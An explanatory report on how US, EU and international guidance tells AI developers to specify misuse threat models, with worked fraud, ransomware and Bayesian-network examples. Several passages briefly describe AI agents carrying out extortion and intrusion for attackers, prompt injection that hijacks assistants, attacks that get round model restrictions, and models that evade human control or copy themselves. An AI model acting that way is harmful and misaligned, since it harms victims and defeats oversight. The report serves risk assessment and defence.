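# How government and standards guidance tells AI developers to specify misuse threats

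## What a misuse threat model contains, and who issues guidance on it

A misuse threat model is a written account of who might use an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do harm, by what steps, with what means and with what result. Companies that build the most capable models write these accounts, ideally before they train or release a model, to work out which dangers to test for and which safeguards to build. These are mostly large general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. They can write, program and answer questions in almost any field, so they can be as useful to a criminal as to anyone else. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have published guidance on misuse threat models, a little of it backed by law and the rest advisory.

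On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. The order defines SI as whatever US law already counts as artificial intelligence, which includes fairly simple software as well as the most advanced models. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions are unchanged for now. "SI" in the title of a federal document therefore means AI, although in the technology industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human intelligence. Agencies have complied unevenly, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same government web pages.

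### Misuse, accidents and models acting on their own

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. This risk combines how likely the harm is with how large it would be. The draft leaves out unintended harm, such as when an AI system misreads a hospital scan or an accounting tool pays the same bill twice.

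A model acting on its own is another separate problem. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, might delete records or break into another computer although no user wanted that. Such a case has no human attacker, so a description of an attacker's skill, money and motive is of little use. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute, made much the same distinction in its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which lists misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as separate sources of harm. Real cases can combine these, as when a fraudster uses an agent that goes further than the fraudster intended.

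Attacks on AI systems are a related but separate subject with its own literature. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page to hijack another person's AI assistant. NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of such attacks in November. However, stealing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, in order to do harm with them is a misuse problem, and developers have to plan for such thieves as well as ordinary paying customers.

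### The parts, in one example

Invoice fraud illustrates the parts of a misuse threat model. A criminal group poses as a company's regular supplier and asks the company to pay its next bill into a new bank account.

A threat model first describes the threat actor, the person, group or state that might misuse the AI model, by skill, resources, time and motive. For example, the actor might be a group of five people who want money and have ordinary computer skills, a few thousand dollars, a year to spend and no accomplice inside the target company. The threat model then lists the chain of tasks the group must complete before it can cause any loss, along with the AI model's contribution to each task.

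| Task | What the group can do without the model | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a company and one of its suppliers | Search public websites and press releases | Some speed |
| Write a payment request in the supplier's manner | Use templates and translation software, with telltale mistakes | A great deal |
| Answer the accounts clerk's questions | Handle a few conversations at a time | A great deal, in many conversations at once |
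| Have a bank account ready for the money | Recruit account holders | Almost nothing |
| Move the money before a bank recalls it | Rely on speed and accomplices | Almost nothing |

The remaining parts are the harm, in this case the company's loss, and its likelihood. The likelihood depends on the model, but also on how many such groups exist, how badly they want to do this, and how good companies and banks are at stopping them.

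The middle and last columns take the most work because, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute noted in its list of the field's challenges, harming the public often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Someone planning a poisoning, for example, still needs the chemicals, and controls on those may matter more than what a chatbot will explain. Other chains are very short. When someone uses a model to make sexual images of a real person without that person's consent, the model performs nearly all the tasks and the harm begins almost at once. The institute counted such images as misuse, along with weapons and cyberattacks.

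The actor matters as much as the chain. A model that finds flaws in software might help a criminal gang extort hospitals or help a state spy on a rival. The capability is the same, but the steps, resources and harm differ, so a developer should write a separate entry for each. NIST calls such an entry a threat profile, while the nearest unit in the European Union's Code of Practice is the risk scenario.

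### Marginal risk, baseline and uplift

Criminals committed invoice fraud long before chatbots existed, so a developer wants to know what risk its model adds to what threat actors could already do with other tools. The guidance calls this marginal risk. The baseline is the tools and knowledge assumed to be available without the model.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the group sends 1,000 false invoices a year. Without the model, victims pay 2% of them, or 20. Banks recall half of these payments in time, so victims lose the other 10, which at $30,000 each is $300,000. With the model, the messages are better written and victims pay 6%, or 60. Banks again recall half, so victims lose $900,000. The marginal risk is the difference, $600,000 a year.

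Now suppose that anyone can already download an older model that raises the payment rate to 5%. The group could then take $750,000 without the new model, so the new model's marginal risk falls to $150,000, a quarter of the earlier figure. The figure fell because the baseline changed, while the new model and the fraud stayed the same.

The most contestable choice in a misuse threat model is whether to count existing models among the tools an attacker already has. The U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to count them, and there is a fair case for that, since withholding a new model would not take the old ones out of circulation. But ten successive releases, each slightly better than the last, can each show a small marginal risk while total losses keep rising. A developer that also recorded total risk, or kept a fixed baseline from before such models existed, would see the increase.

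Uplift, a narrower idea than marginal risk, is the improvement in a person's performance of a task that comes from using the model. In the example, it is the rise from 2% to 6% in the share of messages that bring a payment. Large uplift may add little marginal risk. If the group has only enough bank accounts to receive 20 payments a year, tripling the success rate of its messages would gain it almost nothing. Marginal risk can also be high with no uplift per message, for example if a model writes messages no better than the group's own but sends 10,000 of them where the group managed 1,000. With enough bank accounts, the losses would then grow tenfold, to $3 million.

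### Why the parts decide what a test means

To test a model for danger, a developer has to choose specific tasks, people and a point of comparison. These choices come from the threat model, even if no one has written it down.

The chain of tasks shows which abilities to test. In the fraud example, a quiz on how bank transfers work would be nearly useless because the group already has that knowledge. A more useful test would check whether accounts clerks can tell the model's messages from a real supplier's, since the model helps most with that step. Even if the clerks could not tell them apart, the fraud as a whole might not be easier, and evaluators would also have to examine the bank accounts to find out.

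The description of the actor determines who should test the safeguards. Developers hire red teams, people who try to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. If a red team of amateurs fails in a week, the developer learns little about what a professional gang could do in a year. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant threat actor, and to make the task easier if the team falls short. It also acknowledged that few companies can imitate a well-funded attacker, and that some imitations would be dangerous or unethical. Testers therefore often have to use a harmless substitute task and argue that the result carries over to the real one.

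The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. Such trials increasingly inform decisions about AI, but Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, found methodological problems at every stage. The baseline in these trials is set by the tools the comparison group may use, and the arithmetic above shows why that choice matters. The same model may look alarming if the comparison group has only a search engine, but harmless if it has last year's chatbot. A report of "no significant uplift" therefore cannot be interpreted unless it states which tools the comparison group had.

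### What legal weight the documents have

Guidance on threat models comes in several kinds of document, and they differ in what happens to a developer that ignores them.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks specific to such models, and the European Commission can fine those that do not. Laws of this sort give little detail on method, which is left to supporting documents. Two kinds of these have a defined legal role. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities treat it as having met the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A developer may also sign a code of practice under the AI Act and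 cite it as its way of complying, but a code is weaker because it does not give that presumption. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Both kinds of document are voluntary, although most companies will find it easier to follow one than to invent an alternative.

No one can fine a developer for disregarding voluntary guidelines, but a customer may write them into a contract, and a court may consider them when deciding whether a company was careless. International standards are also voluntary until a law or contract refers to them.

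Much of the American material is also in draft. NIST published the misuse guideline quoted above as a second public draft in January 2025. It usually starts with an "initial public draft", takes comments for some weeks or months, and may then revise the text, issue a second draft, finalize it or abandon it. Developers can follow a draft in the meantime, but the agency may later change its guidance. A final version is stable but still not binding. When NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for example, it said its aim was voluntary adoption.

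Political pledges are the least binding kind of guidance. Companies or governments sign a list of promises, and they risk at most their reputation if they break one. A recent American example is the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence with six leading developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the official implementing the accord may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body, which could attach some rules to the promises.

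### The issuing bodies

- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance and does not regulate AI companies.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the part of NIST that deals with the most capable models.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models and publishes its methods. It was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.
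- The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and oversaw the drafting of the Code of Practice.
- CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write harmonised standards at the Commission's request.
- ISO and IEC are their worldwide counterparts, with national standards bodies as members.
- The G7 group of large industrial democracies agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments gathered commitments from companies at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

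The American centre has changed the most of these, with two new names since it began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). The SI order gave it its present name, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to guard against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American technology.

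The centre has limited resources for this work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press account that ABC News carried in November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre also has no permanent head. One director was hired and fired within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in.

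The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The halt seems fairly recent, because the centre's page still carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear politics or deference to the industry will influence the findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

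Agencies have continued to issue guidance for developers. In October 2026 NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, working with the National Security Agency, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents, as gHale (2026) reported in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. On 24 November CAISSI released a draft on measuring uplift, which NIST announced as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

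## Cybersecurity risk assessment standards as a template

Computer security specialists documented who might attack a system, and how, long before chatbots existed. AI developers can borrow much of their method. A standard American text is NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). NIST wrote it with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies for use across the federal government, and companies can choose to follow it. NIST's draft on misuse risk refers AI developers to it.

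The guide only partly fits AI developers' problem. A typical assessor wants to protect a particular system, such as a hospital's network, and can inspect it. An AI developer wants to know whether its product will help somebody attack a hospital the developer has never dealt with.

### The six tasks of an assessment

After settling the purpose, scope and assumptions, the assessor has six tasks. NIST lists them in order but expects assessors to go back and forth between them.

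1. List the threat sources, the people or things that could cause harm. These include attackers, careless staff, failing equipment and natural disasters.
2. List the threat events, meaning what each source could do, such as send a deceptive email or flood a server room.
3. Find the vulnerabilities that those events could exploit, along with "predisposing conditions", standing facts that make harm more or less likely. A computer with no network connection, for example, is hard to attack from a distance.
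4. Judge the likelihood of harm within a stated period, such as the next year.
5. Judge the impact on the organisation, on individuals, on other organisations and on the country.
6. Combine likelihood and impact into a level of risk.

A threat scenario is a series of threat events in chronological order. The order is useful because some weaknesses matter only after the attacker has exploited others. For example, a poorly protected database may be safe until someone steals a password to the network around it. Later tasks in a misuse threat model can likewise depend on earlier ones.

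NIST offers five levels for most of these judgments, from Very Low to Very High. Each level has a score (0, 2, 5, 8 or 10) and a band on a 100-point scale. The bands vary widely in width, with Moderate running from 21 to 79 and Very High only from 96 to 100. Organisations may adjust the scales or use their own.

The assessor rates each attacker's capability, intent and targeting. Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunities. An attacker at the bottom of the scale would struggle to succeed even once, while one at the top can keep up several coordinated attacks. Intent covers the damage attackers want to do and how carefully they hide. The scale runs from vandals who deface a website and do not care who notices to attackers who want to destroy an organisation's main work. Targeting covers how narrowly attackers choose their victims. Those at the low end will attack anyone, while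 those at the high end study one organisation, including particular employees and suppliers.

Likelihood then has two parts. The first is the chance that an attacker starts an attack, which depends on capability, intent and targeting. NIST reasons that attackers will not start if they know the attack is beyond them, do not expect it to achieve their aims, or are not interested in that organisation. The second is the chance that an attack does damage once it has started, which depends on the attacker's capability and the organisation's weaknesses. A large bank may face attacks every day and suffer little, while a village clinic that has never been attacked might lose all its records on the first attempt. Both could receive the same overall likelihood rating, although they need quite different remedies.

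### Ransomware at one hospital

An imaginary hospital wants to rate its risk over the next year from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that the owner cannot use them without paying. Its doctors log in from home with only a password. The hospital has bought a second login check, such as a code on a phone, but has not installed it yet. In the meantime, an alarm catches some suspicious logins. The backups are on the same network as everything else, so an attacker could encrypt those too. Ransomware hit a neighbouring hospital last year, which makes the event "Expected" on NIST's scale of relevance, one grade below the rating for an attack the hospital has seen itself.

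| Factor | Rating | Score out of 10 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang's capability | Moderate | 5 | It has moderate means and several successes behind it |
| Gang's intent | Moderate | 5 | It wants a foothold in the network, hides until it is ready and will disrupt care to get paid |
| Gang's targeting | Low | 2 | It looks for any poorly defended hospital |
| Severity of the login weakness | High | 8 | The hospital has a remedy but has not installed it |
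| Likelihood that the gang attacks | Moderate | 5 | It attacks hospitals but has many to choose from |
| Likelihood that an attack does damage | High | 8 | One stolen password could expose both files and backups |
| Impact | High | 8 | The hospital could lose emergency care, and patients could die |

The assessor judges the likelihood of attack from capability, intent and targeting, without a formula, and records the reason. NIST then provides two lookup tables, which organisations may replace with their own rules. The first table combines the two parts of likelihood.

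| Likelihood of attack and of damage | Damage Very Low | Damage Low | Damage Moderate | Damage High | Damage Very High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Very High | Low | Moderate | High | Very High | Very High |
| Attack High | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High | Very High |
| Attack Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Attack Low | Very Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
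| Attack Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low | Low |

The hospital's row is Moderate and its column is High, so its overall likelihood is Moderate. In the other table, which combines overall likelihood with impact, a Moderate likelihood and a High impact give a Moderate risk.

The hospital can now see how a change would affect its risk. If it installs the second login check and moves its backups, the likelihood of damage might fall to Low, which would make the overall likelihood and the risk Low too. If instead the gang announces that it is targeting hospitals in that region, the likelihood of an attack might rise to High, and the overall likelihood and risk would also become High. This is a quick and quite useful way to decide what to fix first.

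It is much less useful as a measurement. If the hospital had rated the likelihood of damage Very High instead of High, the table would have given a High overall likelihood, even though the likelihood of an attack was only Moderate. But the probability that an attack happens and does damage cannot exceed the probability that it happens. If the chance of an attack is 50% and the chance that it would do damage is 97%, the chance of both is 48.5%. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that its "likelihood" is a score based on evidence, experience and judgment, not likelihood in the strict sense. A cautious organisation may want a table that errs upwards, but multiplying the result by a sum of money does not give an expected loss.

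The risk rating also depends on the rule for combining the two likelihoods. NIST permits several rules, including taking the higher likelihood, the lower, or a weighted average. Taking the higher makes the hospital's overall likelihood and risk both High, while taking the lower keeps both Moderate. A reader therefore cannot interpret the rating without knowing the rule, which NIST tells organisations to state.

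The scales are also vaguer for attackers than for accidents. NIST ties the levels for accidents to frequencies, with Moderate meaning between one and ten times a year, but for attackers Moderate means only "somewhat likely". The intent scale suits spies and saboteurs better than a gang that wants money, because none of its levels describes a financial motive, so the gang's Moderate rating is based on its methods.

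### Starting from events, assets or known attacks

An assessor can start with the attackers, the assets worth protecting or the known weaknesses. All three approaches use the same factors, but NIST warns that the starting point can bias the results and leave out some risks. It suggests a second analysis from a different starting point.

ISO/IEC 27005:2022, the international standard on managing information security risk, offers a similar choice between an event-based and an asset-based approach. It adapts the general risk process of ISO 31000, as ISO/IEC 23894 does for AI. In the event-based approach, the assessor asks who might want to harm the organisation, what they would be after and which outsiders they might go through. The hospital might write that a gang wants a ransom and could get in through the company that maintains its scanners. In the asset-based approach, the assessor lists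 valuable information and processes, then the computers, people and buildings that support them, and looks for threats to each and weaknesses in it. The hospital might then find that its patient records depend on a server whose software no one has updated since spring.

The event-based approach is faster and better at catching attacks that come through a partner. The asset-based approach can find overlooked assets, such as a forgotten server, but the list can become very long. The event-based approach is the natural choice for AI misuse because it begins with a person and a goal. A developer cannot list every computer that its users might attack, but it should list its own assets when the worry is that someone will steal a model's weights.

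Neither approach describes what attackers actually do. For this, many security teams use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour in real intrusions, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques under tactics, the attacker's immediate goals, such as getting into a network, moving between machines or stealing data. In ATT&CK's terms, the attack on the hospital might consist of phishing (tricking someone with a deceptive message), using a valid account and encrypting data. Each technique's entry lists groups that have used it and ways to detect or prevent it, so the hospital can check which steps would set off its alarms. NIST's guide also lists sample attacks, but ATT&CK is more detailed and MITRE updates it regularly.

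An AI developer can take the steps of a cyberattack from ATT&CK and test its model on each one. ATT&CK records which techniques attackers have used, but not how likely they are to use them again. Techniques that only an AI model would make practical may be missing, because the catalogue is based on past intrusions. For harms outside computing, such as poisoning, the developer needs another list. Attackers can use these catalogues too. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a malware laboratory that investigators uncovered in June 2026. Its operators had AI agents find new techniques in security research, match them to known cybersecurity frameworks, try them out and report the results.

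### What carries over to AI misuse

NIST's definition of a threat is an awkward starting point for an AI developer. In the 2012 guide, a threat harms people or organisations through an information system, via unauthorised access, the destruction, disclosure or alteration of information, or a loss of service. When a paying customer asks a chatbot for a convincing email to a nurse and gets one, none of these has happened to the developer's system, which has worked normally. Theft of model weights does fit the definition, and a developer can assess that risk using the guide largely as written.

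The description of the attacker carries over well, except that the attacker's capability depends partly on the developer's own product, whereas the hospital could treat the gang's capability as a fact about the outside world. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned for ways in, stole credentials and data, and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. Judging by skills alone, an assessor might have rated this person's capability Low, which on NIST's scale means limited expertise and resources for even one successful attack. A developer therefore has to rate each threat actor twice, once without the model and once with it.

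The two-part likelihood is worth keeping for the same reason. Without an AI model, a weaker gang than the one in the hospital example might have a Low likelihood of attacking and a Low likelihood of doing damage. If the impact is High, NIST's tables then give a Low risk. With the model, both likelihoods rise to Moderate, and so does the risk. This increase is roughly the marginal risk.

Separating the likelihood of an attempt from the likelihood that it succeeds shows a gap in the evidence from uplift trials. Because the organisers tell all the participants to try, a trial can provide some evidence about success but cannot measure how many more people would make an attempt once they knew it was within their reach. NIST's reasoning about attackers suggests that this number would rise.

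The five levels are too coarse to measure marginal risk, however. If a model raises the score for successful attacks from 25 to 75, both scores are rated Moderate. A developer comparing two versions of the same model needs a finer scale or actual probabilities.

NIST uses "threat shifting" to describe how attackers respond to a defence by waiting, adding resources, changing their method or choosing an easier target. The idea also applies to AI misuse, but it has different implications for the assessor. A hospital has reduced its own risk if better passwords send the gang to another hospital, but the public may be no safer if an AI developer's safeguards send the gang to another company's model. To judge how much harm a safeguard prevents, the assessor therefore has to find out what else attackers could use, which is the baseline question again. GAO cites a case from February 2026 in which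 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services for one campaign, and each company may have seen only part of it.

### Unknown victims and missing data

The search for vulnerabilities mostly doesn't transfer to AI misuse. A developer can examine its own safeguards, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests and how easily users get round the refusals. But the damage also depends on the victims' defences. The attacker in the February case got into devices with stolen credentials, and according to GAO those devices had weak passwords and no second login check. None of the AI companies could have inspected them beforehand. The best a developer can do is assume a typical victim, perhaps based on surveys of a sector, and write the assumption down. The estimated risk will be very different if the developer assumes the victims are well-run banks rather than small clinics.

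Rating one victim at a time can also hide a large harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises the yearly chance of a damaging ransomware attack from 1% to 1.5% at each of 5,000 hospitals. Each hospital would probably rate both likelihoods Very Low, and even with a High impact its risk would stay Low. Across all 5,000, damaging attacks would rise from 50 to 75 a year.

NIST's table never rates a risk above the level of its impact, so a small harm remains a small risk however often it occurs. To account for repeated harms, NIST offers the option, in special situations, of defining the whole series as a single threat event and rating the cumulative damage. An AI developer with millions of users should probably do this routinely, since fraud and harassment consist largely of many small harms.

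For evidence, the hospital can use its own security logs and ask its neighbours and other hospitals what they have seen. The equivalent arrangements for AI misuse are still new. In a November 2026 report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST listed evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work. Multiple experts told GAO that insufficient data sharing was a key challenge.

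Unlike a hospital, developers can draw on records of what people do with their models. Anthropic's investigators described the extortion of the 17 organisations, and in November 2025 they reported that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group (cited by Jackson and colleagues). Such cases are valuable for writing scenarios but much weaker for estimating how often misuse occurs, because they include only the people whom a company caught on its own service. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no such record.

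When evidence is this thin, the risk rating depends largely on the assessor's assumptions. NIST notes that because the behaviour of highly skilled attackers is hard to predict, organisations may assume that an attack is certain, that it is unlikely if no one has observed it, or anything in between. Under NIST's tables, a misuse threat with a High impact and a Moderate likelihood of damage is a High risk if the assessor treats the attempt as almost certain, but a Low risk if the assessor rates the attempt Low because it has never happened. Both ratings follow the guide, so readers should be suspicious of a single rating for a new kind of misuse, and developers should show the result under each assumption.

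### NIST's newer drafts

NIST has since written more about AI and security, but mostly from the point of view of an organisation protecting itself. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in subject, and applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its three parts cover protecting an organisation's AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend"), and withstanding attacks that use AI ("Thwart").

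"Thwart" covers the same gang as a misuse threat model, but from the victim's side. A hospital could use it to prepare for more convincing phishing emails. An AI developer could use it to learn what defences a careful victim might have, which would inform the threat model's assumption about typical victims. Deciding whether a model gives the gang too much help is a different task. NIST called the December 2025 text a "preliminary draft" and took comments until 30 January 2026 to prepare an initial public draft.

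*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems dated 9 November 2026, covers a different set of attackers. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This edition concentrates on AI agents. One of its five authors is from UK AISI, and NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

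There is some overlap with misuse. For generative AI, which produces text or images, NIST's earlier series listed "misuse attacks" beside three other classes: evasion (altering an input to fool the model), poisoning (corrupting its training data) and attacks on privacy. A misuse attack gets round the restrictions that a model's owner has put on it. This is often the first step in a misuse scenario, and the catalogue gives developers and red teams a common vocabulary for it. Because the catalogue classifies attacks on models, it does not cover what the user then does with the answer, to whom, or how successfully. Some misuse also needs no such attack. For example, a model may write a polite email about a changed bank account because the request looks harmless.

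NIST's advice on wider business risk has a similar limit. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a draft from October will help organisations compare technology risks, including those from "super intelligence", in financial, mission and reputational terms. A developer that measured misuse only in these terms would count the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow a fraud but could miss the victims' losses, especially if no one traced the fraud to its model.

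### Probabilities in place of ratings

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, address the developer's problem more directly by asking when a model's contribution to cyberattacks becomes intolerable. They argue that this threshold should be a number, even an uncertain one, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to it. They reviewed the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies as of 2025 and found that most had little grounding in specific threat models. They considered government thresholds vague or too general.

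The collected company texts support this, though unevenly. Amazon's threshold specifies both an actor (someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks) and a baseline (other publicly available research and tools). OpenAI's "High" threshold describes what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, but doesn't specify a particular attacker. Meta starts from outcomes such as large-scale fraud. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without setting a threshold. A test result that crossed one company's threshold might therefore have no clear meaning under another's.

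Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley propose using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts depend on which and a table of probabilities for each fact. The probabilities can come from test results, red-team findings and reports of real attacks. Their case study is AI-assisted phishing.

A very small network for the hospital, with invented numbers, shows how the arithmetic works. Half of the gangs that send phishing emails to the hospital have a capable AI model. A gang with the model gets a password 30% of the time, and a gang without it 10% of the time. A stolen password leads to a damaging ransomware attack in 20% of cases, whether or not the gang has the model.

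The chance that a gang gets a password is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 20%. The chance of a damaging attack is 20% of that, or 4%. It would be 6% if every gang had the model and 2% if none did. A developer could set its threshold at 5%, for example, and add safeguards before any release that would push the chance of a damaging attack above that threshold. Unlike NIST's lookup table, this calculation can never give a damaging attack a higher likelihood than an attack of any kind.

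Readers can trace how new evidence changes the answer. If a trial showed that gangs with the model succeed 20% of the time instead of 30%, the 4% would fall to 3%. Analysts can also use the network to reason from an effect back to its cause. If the hospital discovers a stolen password, the probability that the gang had the model rises from 50% to 75%, because gangs with the model account for 15 of the 20 percentage points in the probability of a stolen password.

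An obvious weakness is that someone has to supply the numbers. The example assumes that a model makes no difference after the password theft, which is convenient but probably false, since a model might also help the gang find the backups. A realistic network would have another arrow there and more probabilities to estimate. NIST warned in 2012 that numerical assessments lose much of their rigour when they contain hidden subjective judgments, and a long network can contain many. But unlike a rating of "Moderate", a network lets a critic find the doubtful figure, change it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

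Better tests would supply some of the missing figures, but evaluators have not agreed on how to run them. In November 2026, GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in a cyberattack. Until evaluators agree, two developers could build the same network, test similar models and still enter different numbers.

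## Executive Order 14110 and the agency reports it produced

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which directed US agencies to study how people might misuse advanced AI models. It also directed the Commerce Department to make the companies building such models report on their work. Other parts of the order covered immigration, jobs and civil rights. NIST wrote its draft on misuse risk under this order, and other bodies wrote reports on weapons, infrastructure, downloadable models and biology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American guidance still uses some of its terms and focuses on much the same dangers.

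### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

The order's main category was the "dual-use foundation model". Under part of the definition, the model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and be useful in many contexts. It also generally had to use self-supervision, which means learning from raw material such as text without people labelling each example.

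The rest of the definition requires that the model perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples, and each covers only some parts of a threat model.

| Danger | Actor | Task | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Non-experts | Design, synthesise, acquire or use a weapon | The actor's money, time and motive, and what the actor could do without the model |
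| Powerful cyberattacks | Not specified | Find and exploit software flaws automatically, against many kinds of target | Who attacks, why, and how much damage follows |
| Evasion of human control or oversight | Not specified | Deceive or obscure | Whether a person is involved at all |

The CBRN example comes closest to a threat profile, but two developers could still read it very differently. One might test the model with biology graduates who have six months and a laboratory, and the other with people who have a weekend and no scientific training, since neither group is expert in weapons. The example also covers only models that lower the barrier "substantially", and the order did not specify a baseline for judging that.

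The cyber example fits both a lone extortionist and a state intelligence service. The example about evading human control may not concern misuse, since the model itself could do the evading.

The three dangers are examples, so other tasks could qualify. The order's opening lines list fraud among the harms of irresponsible AI use. But a model that helped the invoice gang would meet the definition only if the losses posed a serious risk to something as large as national economic security.

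A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using the dangerous abilities. This clause is particularly useful for threat modelling because it meant developers had to consider what the model could do without safeguards, which is probably the form in which someone who stole the weights would have it. The definition covered only what a model could do, not how likely misuse was.

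### The reporting duty and its numbers

A company can hardly know before training whether a model will be good at dangerous tasks. For reporting, the order therefore used computing power as a stand-in, until the Commerce Department set other conditions. It counted operations, meaning single calculations such as the multiplication of two numbers, and set three thresholds:

- 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train any model
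- 10²³ operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second

A cluster exactly at the order's threshold for clusters, running at its full theoretical speed, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general threshold for models. It would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or less than 17 minutes. Real training is slower, but the biological threshold still requires only a thousandth as much computation. As worded, the biological rule could also cover a model with too few parameters to meet the definition.

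The reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a law the government uses to secure supplies for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

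Until NIST wrote guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report any red-team results on four subjects: help for "non-state actors" with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The order's definition refers to non-experts rather than non-state actors. A terrorist group that employs trained biologists is a non-state actor but not a non-expert, and a model that is little use to those biologists might help a beginner a great deal. The order did not require companies to test both groups or to use the same comparison group, so two companies could have reported results that were not comparable.

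A separate provision dealt with attackers who train their own models. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. These reports would have identified a possible threat actor, whereas the reports on red-team tests described only what an unknown user might do.

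### Homeland Security on weapons and infrastructure

The order gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 180 days to assess how AI might help someone develop or produce CBRN weapons. DHS delivered its report to the White House in April 2024 and published it in June. DHS concluded that publicly available AI tools could make it easier for malicious people to find information on developing and delivering chemical and biological weapons, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024).

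DHS also considered laboratory access a remaining hurdle for such people, but warned that "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, might offer a way round it, possibly anonymously. It added that weaknesses in American chemical and biological regulation, combined with more use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely. That warning covers unintentional outcomes as well as misuse. Weak regulation is a predisposing condition in the terms of NIST's 2012 guide.

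Axios reported in *DHS* (2024) that some of the chemical and biological models DHS examined had high failure rates and produced made-up information. DHS expected further development to improve their accuracy. It also saw defensive uses for AI, such as spotting signs of an attack early or tracing a weapon to its source.

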